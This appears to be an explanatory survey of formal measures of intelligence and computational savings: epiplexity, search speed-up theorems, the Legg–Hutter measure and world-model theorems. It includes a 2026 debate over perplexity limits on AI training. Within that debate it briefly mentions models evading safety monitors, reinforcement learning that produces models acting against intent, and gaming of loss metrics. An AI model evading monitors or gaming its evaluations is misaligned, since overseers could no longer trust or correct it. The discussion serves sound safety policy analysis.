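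But someone who doesn't have the seed can't predict the next bit. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time (roughly, time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length), the time-bounded entropy of such a string is almost its full length. A fast model that saved a noticeable number of bits could be used to tell the string from coin tosses, and no fast test can do that if the generator is secure. The best polynomial-time model therefore treats all strings as equally likely. That model is a tiny program, so the epiplexity is close to a constant. The result depends on the existence of secure generators, which cryptographers believe in but haven't proved.

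It is harder to prove that data can have a lot of epiplexity. Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues show that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but a logarithm grows very slowly. Most of the evidence for large amounts of learnable structure therefore comes from experiments.

### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues experimented with Rules 15, 30 and 54, three cellular automata with equally simple rules. Under Rule 15, the new cell is the opposite of its left neighbour. Rule 54 is Rule 30 with the roles of the cell and its left neighbour swapped, so the new cell is the old cell XOR (the left neighbour OR the right neighbour). For each rule, they trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict from a row of 64 cells what the row would be 48 steps later.

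They couldn't search all possible programs for the shortest description, so they estimated epiplexity from the networks' training. The rough method adds up how far the prediction error at each stage of training exceeds the final error. If the error falls slowly and a long way, the network has absorbed a lot of information. The more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and counts the bits needed to send the student that data, given what it can already predict. The rough estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank data sets similarly.

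| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Prediction error during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | falls quickly, then levels off |
| 30 | high | almost none | does not improve |
| 54 | medium | high | keeps falling slowly |

Rule 15 is easy because 48 reversals cancel out, so each cell is a copy of the cell that was 48 places to its left. Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row, and a network can partly predict the result by learning how they move and collide.

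These results fit the theory well, but they don't quite measure the quantity it defines. Simulating 64 cells for 48 steps takes only 3,072 cell updates, far less computation than the transformers used. A short program that ran the rule would predict every row perfectly, so by the formal definition all three data sets should have low epiplexity and no entropy. Finzi and colleagues mention that using one kind of network can distort the estimates. They expect the effect to be minor in most cases, but it is large for these automata. The estimates are better understood as measures of what a transformer learns when it has to predict the final row in one go.

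Another experiment used Rule 54 again, this time over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others, which the paper calls looped, predicted the row after 4 steps, then after 8, and so on up to 64. The totals for the looped networks included the time and bits they used on the intermediate rows.

With little computation, the direct networks gave the shortest total description. As the compute budget grew, their predictions improved and their epiplexity increased, probably because they were learning to recognise more types of glider and collision. Beyond a certain budget, the looped networks suddenly became better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the looped networks had learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly.

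So the observer with less computation needed the longer program. The switch was in which type of network gave the shortest description, not in the strategy of any single network. The looped networks also had the intermediate rows to learn from. The explanation in terms of gliders comes from the pattern of results, not from looking inside the networks. Networks that worked in 2, 4 or 8 stages had no advantage over the direct ones.

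Finzi and colleagues regard the drop as unusual. For natural data, where brute-force simulation is infeasible, they expect more computation to reveal more structure. They compared website text, chess games and small pictures, and found that the text had the most epiplexity. The pictures had the least, even though they contained the most total information, because more than 99 per cent of that information was unpredictable pixel detail.

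Some evidence suggests that the extra structure is useful on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games that gave either the moves followed by the final position, or the final position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but the reverse is much harder. The harder order produced higher epiplexity. After some further training on new tasks, the networks trained on that order solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were considerably better at judging which side was ahead. This is only one comparison, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

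### How experience speeds up a search

Using past experience to guess better also saves computation. The factor 2^(l(A)) in universal search is enormous because the search starts without any information about which programs are likely to work. Ray Solomonoff pointed out that experience can be used to give useful programs shorter codes, so that the search reaches them sooner. For example, if many past solutions used the same piece of code, giving that piece a short name makes every new program that uses it easier to find.

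Achille and Soatto turn this into a theorem for systems such as language models, which produce a chain of steps with some randomness. If a model gives a solution path h the probability ν(h), its code length is l(h) = log2(1/ν(h)). They define the search time for that path as

τ(h) = T(h)/ν(h) = 2^(l(h)) · T(h),

where T(h) is the number of steps in the path. Dividing by the probability stops lucky guesses from looking like real savings. Suppose a machine searches for an n-bit password and guesses the first k bits at random. A successful run takes about 2^(n−k) steps instead of 2^n, but only one run in 2^k succeeds, so τ is still 2^n.

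After the model has learned from data D, the code length of the path changes to l(h | D). The path itself is the same, so T(h) cancels when the old search time is divided by the new one, and

log2(speed-up) = l(h) − l(h | D).

The right-hand side is the amount of information the data give about the solution, measured with the model's own codes. If training cuts the code for a proof from 40 bits to 25, the search becomes 2^15, or 32,768, times faster. A hint in the prompt that provides ten useful bits can likewise make the search about a thousand times faster.

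The theorem assumes a checker that can recognise a correct solution, as there is for a formal proof or a program with a set of tests. Achille and Soatto admit that this is narrow. A builder who wants to know whether a bridge will stand can check only with a model, which could be wrong, or by building the bridge. The theorem also assumes that the system divides its time sensibly among many partial attempts. If it repeatedly picks one attempt at random and runs it to the end, a few extremely long attempts can make the expected time infinite.

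Because T(h) cancels, the theorem measures only the saving in guesswork. The doubling trick for Rule 90 saves computation differently, by replacing a million updates with a single XOR. Achille and Soatto discuss this kind of saving separately, using the example of the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for breaking a signal into frequencies. A language model that has learned the method may still need thousands of words of reasoning to carry it out, while a dedicated tool or built-in circuit could do it in one step.

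They also prove a limit. If a process q generates both the training data and the new task, then

log2(speed-up) ≤ K(q),

where K(q) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process. They conclude that learning helps most when the world is complex, because a simple world has little to teach. This sounds like the opposite of Occam's razor, but the limit is a loose one. A process that takes only 100 bits to describe would still allow a speed-up of about 10^30. It also assumes that the solver starts out with the best possible compressor. A real solver starts with something much worse, so it can gain more than the limit suggests, even from a simple process such as chess.

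A system of this kind doesn't need to learn if it has unlimited time. A chess program, for example, could find the best move by searching every continuation. Achille and Soatto predict that systems given more time may eventually rely more on brute force and retain less information from their training. This prediction comes from their theory, not from an experiment. They call such systems savants, and propose rewarding correct answers while subtracting a penalty for the time taken.

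A time limit can also make it sensible to learn something less general. Achille and Soatto describe an animal that needs to know how fast a feather falls. The laws of motion and air resistance would cover every case, including a feather in a vacuum, but the calculation might take too long. Remembering that feathers fall slowly is less accurate but more useful for survival. An account based on computational savings therefore doesn't always favour the deepest explanation, whereas the argument from compression tends to.

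### Whether training counts

The speed-up theorem compares the time it takes to find a solution before and after training, but does not count the computation used in training. This can make a method look far better than it is. If only the time per answer counted, the lookup table would be the best way to divide the 100 packages, even though filling it in would require solving about 10^30 problems.

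A shortcut reduces total computation when it saves more across all its uses than it took to find. If discovering the doubling trick for Rule 90 took 10 billion steps of computation, the trick would make up for that after about 9,500 questions about the state of a cell after 1,024 steps of the rule. For a single question, running the rule directly would take less computation than finding the trick.

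Finzi and colleagues count both training and using a model toward their time limit. By their estimate, training a network takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and using it takes about 2. As the limit grows, the best amount of training data under their rough method approaches the amount of data to be predicted, so training's share of the total computation approaches three quarters. They prefer a single limit because, if only the time spent using a model counted, the best model might be one that takes too much computation for anyone to find.

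Computation used in training can reasonably be counted or left out, depending on the question. An outfielder who has practised for years can predict where a ball will land in time to catch it, and the years of practice don't slow that prediction. But they matter to a coach who wants to know whether the practice was worth it. Anyone who claims that one agent saves more computation than another needs to specify whether they include training, and how many later uses they spread it over.

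### Savings relative to a question

The saving also depends on what someone wants to know. For a ring of 10,000 cells that follows Rule 90, direct simulation of the whole ring for 1,024 steps takes 10,240,000 updates. The shortcut gives these results:

| What is wanted | Direct simulation | Shortcut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell after 1,024 steps | 1,048,576 | 1 | about a million |
| The whole ring after 1,024 steps | 10,240,000 | 10,000 | 1,024 |
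| The ring at every step along the way | 10,240,000 | 10,240,000 | 1 |

No method can save anything on the last task, because just writing down the answer takes 10,240,000 operations.

The difficulty of a prediction also depends on its direction. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on 8 steps of Rule 30. The networks learned to predict the final row from the starting row as well as is theoretically possible. They fell short of the best possible prediction when predicting the starting row from the final row, and the gap persisted as the rows got longer. In another test, the researchers hid a few of the starting cells and asked for the row 4 steps later. The computation needed to learn this task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the networks were testing every possible combination.

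So we can't give a process or an agent a single figure for its computational saving. The figure depends on the question, the acceptable margin of error and the method used for comparison, and someone has to choose all three. The phrase "the result that matters" in the definition leaves this choice implicit. An agent's goal can determine which results matter. For example, an outfielder trying to catch a ball needs to know where it will come down, but not how it will be spinning.

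### An agent smaller than its world

An agent that is part of the world can't contain a complete model of it. A memory of m bits has 2^m possible states, and a world that includes this memory and anything else has more, so some different world states must correspond to the same memory state. A complete model would also have to include the agent, and therefore a copy of the model itself, a copy inside that copy, and so on.

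Self-prediction has a further limit that more computing power can't remove. If an agent always predicted its next action and then did the opposite, every prediction would be wrong. So no method can guarantee correct predictions of every agent that has access to those predictions.

A useful model only has to predict some things about some parts of the world, so these arguments against running a miniature copy of it don't defeat the idea of cheap simulation. People planning a path through a maze, for example, seem to leave out many of the obstacles. An agent can also keep information outside itself. Achille and Soatto argue that a model with a fixed amount of memory can never match human writing perfectly, because the number of facts that texts refer to seems to keep growing with the amount of text. An agent with an external store doesn't have this limit.

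Whether such partial models work depends on the world. If everything behaved like the centre column of Rule 30, an agent could predict averages but hardly any individual events. A world that followed Rule 90 would be easy to predict, but it could hardly contain an agent, because its patterns pass through each other without interacting. Agents seem to need a world between these two, with objects that last and interact in regular ways, as the gliders of Rule 54 do.

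A small model can be useful even when exact prediction fails. Finzi and colleagues tested this with the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape. The system is chaotic, so small errors grow until the prediction is useless. About 1.4 bits of information about the starting point lose their predictive value in each Lyapunov time, the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. A starting position recorded to 10 bits is therefore almost no help in predicting the system's position after about seven Lyapunov times.

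One language model was trained to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times ahead from the starting position, and another was trained to predict it without the starting position. The two did almost equally well, so knowing the start barely helped. The model could not predict where the system would be at that moment, but it had learned the shape of the butterfly reasonably well and could estimate how likely the system was to be in each region.

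## Measures of intelligence based on simplicity and cost

Description length and computational savings describe one prediction at a time. A measure that compares whole agents has to combine results on many tasks into one score, which means deciding how much each task counts and which resources to include. The best-known formal measure, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives simple tasks more weight and ignores the resources an agent uses. Several other measures include time, experience or energy.

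### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, start from psychologists' definitions and condense them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain at greater length, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. This cap replaces the usual discounting of later rewards, so the score doesn't depend on a choice of discount rate.

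There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think intelligence includes using Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how hard it is. For example, a very complex environment is easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

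Suppose, for example, that an agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, and observes only its reward. In the first environment, pressing 1 in round k earns 2^(−k) and pressing 0 earns nothing. In the second, the agent earns 2^(−k) whenever it presses a different button from last time. The third models a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can press 0 to rest, which earns 2^(−k−4), or 1 to climb, which earns nothing. In the round after a climb, it slides down and earns 2^(−k), whichever button it presses. The last two environments are adapted from Legg and Hutter.

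One agent, the learner, starts with 1, then repeats its last press if that press earned something and switches if it didn't. The other, the alternator, presses 1, 0, 1, 0 forever and ignores its rewards. The complexities in this table are invented:

| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Learner's reward | Alternator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Alternate | 5 | 1/32 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
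| Slide | 6 | 1/64 | 17/64 | 1/3 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.140** | **0.104** |

The learner wins because it does best in the simplest environment. On the slide, it climbs once, slides down, and then rests at the bottom forever, because resting always earns a small reward. An agent needs to look further ahead to avoid this trap. The same measure gives the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails to exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere.

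### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter's AIXI is the theoretical agent that maximises this kind of score. Before each action, it considers every environment program that fits what it has observed, giving simpler programs more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan, each of which specifies how to respond to later observations, and takes the first action of the best plan.

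In the example, a version of AIXI limited to these three environments would press 1 first. If that earned a reward, it would have to be in the first environment, so it would keep pressing 1. Otherwise it would alternate, which is the best policy in both of the others. It would earn 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the most possible in each, for a weighted total of 0.146.

The real AIXI considers infinitely many environments, and no computer can run it. The score is uncomputable too, because K is. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a computable version limited to programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action, but it needs roughly t · 2^l steps to choose each action. If l is 300 and t is 1,000, that is about 10^93 steps.

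### The choice of reference machine

An agent's score depends on the programming language, or reference machine, used to measure K. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among reasonable languages to matter little, because it changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But K is in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In the small example, if another language described the second environment in 3 bits and the first in 5, the learner would score 0.077 and the alternator 0.089, so the alternator would count as more intelligent even though it learns nothing.

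Jan Leike and Hutter proved a much stronger version of this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Every computable policy scores close to the maximum under some reference machine, and an AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum under another.

Their proof uses a machine on which the shortest programs describe a world where any departure from a chosen policy means zero reward forever. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy as long as it expects some reward from doing so. It never learns that the punishment isn't real, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out. Solomonoff induction recovers from a poor choice of language because it receives the same data whatever it predicts. An agent has to act to get some of its data, and a bad starting assumption can stop it from taking those actions.

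This is a serious objection to calling the score objective. It matters less for comparisons in which everyone agrees on a language and a set of tasks beforehand, although they then decide by agreement much of what the theory was supposed to determine.

### Where the reward comes from

In the Legg–Hutter framework, as in Sutton and Barto's, the reward comes from outside the agent, so that the agent can't set it at will. Legg and Hutter admit this is odd, because pain, for example, is a person's interpretation of touching something hot, not a property of the hot object. They say the most accurate framework would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent. They merge the goal system into the environment for convenience.

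The score therefore covers every computable reward, including ones nobody would want an agent to pursue. A high score is evidence that an agent can pursue many goals, but it doesn't show which goal the agent will have once deployed.

McCane's intervention complexity, proposed in 2026, derives the reward from the environment, which would remove the arbitrary choice of supplying one separately. The derived reward can reflect what an agent's designers want only if their wishes are already part of the environment.

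### Counting time and experience

Like Choi's measure, the Legg–Hutter score does not account for how long an agent takes to work out its answers. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber extend the measure to finite time and replace the infinite sum with a sample of games written in a game description language. This makes a practical test possible, but the design of the language determines which games are likely to appear, so a milder form of the reference machine problem remains.

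François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because designers can buy it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some averaging and weighting, each task contributes

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

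Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the best short program for the training examples doesn't provide. Priors are the share already in the system at the start, and experience is the share it takes in during training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both have priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.4 and the other 0.9, dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives them scores of 1.0 and 0.5.

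Chollet measures all these shares with Kolmogorov complexity, so his formula is also uncomputable. It accounts for information but not for computation, time, energy or risk, though he mentions that others might want to include them. A system that needed a year of search to learn from three examples could therefore still get an excellent score.

### Counting resources and energy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal covers resources of every kind. He first measures optimisation power, which is how small a target the agent hits among the possible outcomes:

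optimisation power = log2(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

He then divides by the resources used. If exactly one of the 2^99 ways of dividing the 100 packages on the loading dock gives equal loads, any method that finds it achieves 99 bits of optimisation. A method that takes a million steps is about 3 × 10^23 times more efficient than one that tries 2^98 divisions, although both find the same division.

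Yudkowsky's measure comes closer to the idea of cheap simulation than the Legg–Hutter score does, but someone still has to decide what counts as a possible outcome. It also needs a way to convert between resources before it can rank a fast agent that uses a lot of memory against a slow one that uses little. Because Yudkowsky wants intelligence to mean efficiency across many domains, he also needs a way to weight them.

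Energy can serve as a common measure of the resources a system uses. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. Elija Perrier combines this limit with formal measures of intelligence in *Watts-per-Intelligence* (2025) to derive lower bounds on the power an intelligent system needs. For example, a machine that erases 10^20 bits per second needs at least about 0.3 watts. A physical theory of intelligence from January 2026 compares the useful work a system does towards a goal with the information it irreversibly processes.

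Real computers use far more energy than the minimum set by Landauer's limit, so the limit is little help in judging which of two existing systems is better designed. Measured electricity use would be more informative, but it also depends on the chips. An energy measure still requires a separate performance score, and any problems with that score affect the measure too.

### Compression and benchmark scores

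Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by measuring how well language models compress text and checking whether this predicts their performance. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2024) did this for about 30 publicly available models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that compressed text into fewer bits per character had higher average benchmark scores. The relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of around −0.95.

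These were base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but not trained to solve problems or act as assistants. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning after pretraining, and this has weakened the link. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* looked at reasoning models with public weights. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, capability scores rose over time 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). The result was similar for code, web text and miscellaneous data. Better compression still goes with better performance, but about half the improvement in this group came from something other than better compression.

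### The dispute over perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, this question became part of a debate about how to slow AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies measure progress by perplexity. Perplexity is another way to express code length. A model that encodes text at an average of two bits per token has a perplexity of 2^2, or 4. Companies usually report its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss.

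In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

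Pachocki published perplexity scores for 13 OpenAI models on company code that was not in their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The slow period raises doubts about perplexity as a measure of intelligence. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from work done after pretraining.

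Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

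On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve and a reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

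| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound.

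Achille and Soatto's theorem suggests why. A search is faster when the path to the solution has a shorter code, and training on problems can shorten that code with little effect on the average code length of ordinary text. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 also do more computation before they answer, and code length doesn't measure that computation.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he argues that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He also expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed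 to recent incidents.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite code length and perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would probably notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

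Perplexity per token is a misleading way to compare companies' models when those models split text differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models each compress a passage to 4,000 bits, one that splits it into 1,000 tokens needs 4 bits per token and one that splits it into 2,000 needs only 2. Counting bits per character, as Huang and colleagues did, solves this problem if everyone uses the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

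They are more worried that companies would keep finding better training methods during the limit and catch up quickly once it ended. They still support the proposal, because a temporary delay would give safety work more time and the rules could improve later. If Ivanov's estimate also holds for the leading closed models, which he doubts we can assume, a cap on perplexity would slow progress substantially, but by no more than half.

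Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to keep consistent over the years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that pretraining loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

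## World models: must a capable agent have one?

The measures in the previous section score an agent by what it achieves or how well it predicts. They don't show whether an agent that achieves a great deal must contain a world model, meaning something that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. Craik suggested that minds contain small-scale models because such models are useful. Several theorems are meant to prove the stronger claim that a good enough agent must have one.

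The theorems mostly support the claim that an agent's behaviour contains enough information for an outsider to reconstruct a model of the world. This is easily confused with the claim that the agent has a part that works as a model, which it consults when it decides what to do. Someone who studies a railway timetable can work out roughly how far apart the stations are, even though the timetable doesn't contain a map. Anyone who hopes to look inside an AI system and read what it expects to happen needs the system to contain a model.

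### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps an outcome steady. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses the example of a thermostat. The state of the system, S, is the temperature outside, and the regulator's response, R, is the amount of heating. Together they determine the outcome, Z, which is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of Z (the average number of bits needed to record Z) as low as possible.

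Suppose that when it is 5 degrees outside, the thermostat sometimes heats the room to 20 degrees and sometimes to 21. If it always chose whichever of the two is more common overall, the room temperature would be more predictable, so the thermostat isn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Varying the response then achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator has one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its response is a function of the system's state.

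This is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. The proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so it never has to infer anything. A device that copies its input to its output could count as a model, however complicated the system is. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a room always at 35 degrees scores as well as one always at 20.

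Wentworth replaces entropy with expected utility and gives the agent its information in two stages. The agent first receives data X and keeps a summary M of them. Later it receives data Y, which determine the problem it faces, and then it acts. Wentworth assumes that the agent decides optimally and keeps no more information in M than this requires, and that the possible problems are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different decisions in at least one problem. He proves that M must then be equivalent to the agent's posterior, the probabilities it should assign to the states of the system after seeing X.

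For example, suppose someone reads a barometer in the morning and must bet in the evening on whether it will rain tomorrow, at odds they don't yet know. To choose the right side at any odds, they have to remember the chance of rain. If they recorded a 30 per cent chance and a 40 per cent chance identically, they would sometimes choose wrongly on a bet worth taking only above 35 per cent. Remembering the exact reading could be unnecessary, because two readings that imply the same chance of rain call for the same bets. If the odds were always even, they would need only one bit, to record whether rain was more likely than not.

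This version does locate the model in a part of the agent, the memory M. But Wentworth's set-up includes M from the start, and the result depends on a penalty for using memory. Without that penalty, the gambler could just keep the barometer reading.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the agent updates as its sensors supply information. The proof doesn't assume that the agent decides optimally or that using memory carries a penalty. An agent counts as a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. The beliefs may be trivial. If the weather is mild enough, a heater left on low will keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and an observer need only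 attribute to it the belief that the weather is mild. Another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same heater, so this kind of model depends partly on the observer.

### Causal models from robust decisions

An agent that has to cope with many changes to its world needs more than a trivial model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes well with enough changes must have learned a causal model, which is a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, along with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. From a causal model, an agent can work out that hosing the road won't make it rain, which it couldn't infer from the correlation between wet roads and rain alone.

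The agent in the theorem makes a single decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on the environment. Local interventions change the environment. Each one alters a single variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force.

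Richens and Everitt's two main assumptions are that the decision does not affect the environmental variables that help determine the utility, and that no single policy is best for every version of the environment. Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, the agent's optimal decisions under every mixture of local interventions determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect the utility. The exceptions need finely tuned probabilities. To reconstruct this model, an experimenter also has to know what the variables are and how the utility depends on them.

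The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a road is wet without seeing it, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rain makes the road wet 80 per cent of the time, but the experimenter doesn't know this figure. The experimenter tells the agent that with probability q someone has made it rain, and that otherwise someone has kept the road dry. The chance of a wet road is then 0.8q. An optimal agent guesses "dry" when this is below one half and "wet" when it is above, so as q rises, the agent switches at q = 0.625. The experimenter can then recover the unknown figure by dividing one half by 0.625, which gives 0.8.

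A similar test, which mixes stopping the rain with wetting the road by hose, gives the chance that the road is wet without rain. If the two figures differ, rain affects the road. In larger environments, the proof repeats this kind of test variable by variable.

The result also holds approximately for agents that fall short of the best possible utility, a shortfall called regret. When regret is small, errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow at most in proportion to it, although the reconstructed graph may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough for low-regret decisions. They tested the reconstruction on simulated agents with various levels of regret in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

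The theorem's conditions are hard for an agent to meet. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who has to know how it affects their diseases and symptoms. To meet these conditions in full, the doctor would have to cope with every possible local change to every relevant variable, including those nobody can observe. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. The theorem's assumption about decisions also rules out most tasks in which an agent acts on its surroundings, such as driving, though they think they could remove it.

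### Extracting a probability from a choice between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that act on their surroundings. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent sees the state at every step and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal rather than a reward, and a deterministic policy chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far.

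A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it, or into alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible chance.

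To see how the extraction works, suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter wants to find this figure and can give the robot goals, but can't look inside it. The experimenter sets a goal that the robot can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in 20 attempts, or turn right first and then have the door open more than k times. After each attempt, the robot returns to the closed door. It can't influence how often the door opens, so its only decision is which way to turn at the start.

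| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.228 | 0.772 | right |
| 13 | 0.392 | 0.608 | right |
| 14 | 0.584 | 0.416 | left |
| 15 | 0.762 | 0.238 | left |

An optimal robot turns right for every k up to 13 and left from 14 onwards. Subtracting one half from the switching point and dividing by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 13.5/20, or 0.675. With 200 attempts, the switch comes at 140 and the estimate is 0.6975. The experimenter needs to see only the robot's first move for each goal, so the robot never has to press the button. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the complete transition function, which is a world model in the sense used here.

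Suppose that δ is 0.4, so the robot may choose any option at least 60 per cent as good as the best one. When k is 13, turning left succeeds with a probability of 0.392 and turning right with a probability of 0.608. The ratio is 64 per cent, so the robot may turn left. When k is 12, the ratio is 29 per cent, so the robot has to turn right. By the same reasoning, it has to turn left when k is 15. Its first left turn therefore comes at 13, 14 or 15, and the estimate is 0.625, 0.675 or 0.725.

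The general proof uses this reasoning for any probability p. At the switching point, the number of openings must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of being that low or lower, and at least the same probability of being that high or higher. A standard inequality about how far a random number can stray from its average then keeps the switching point close to p times the number of attempts. The resulting bound on the error is

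|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

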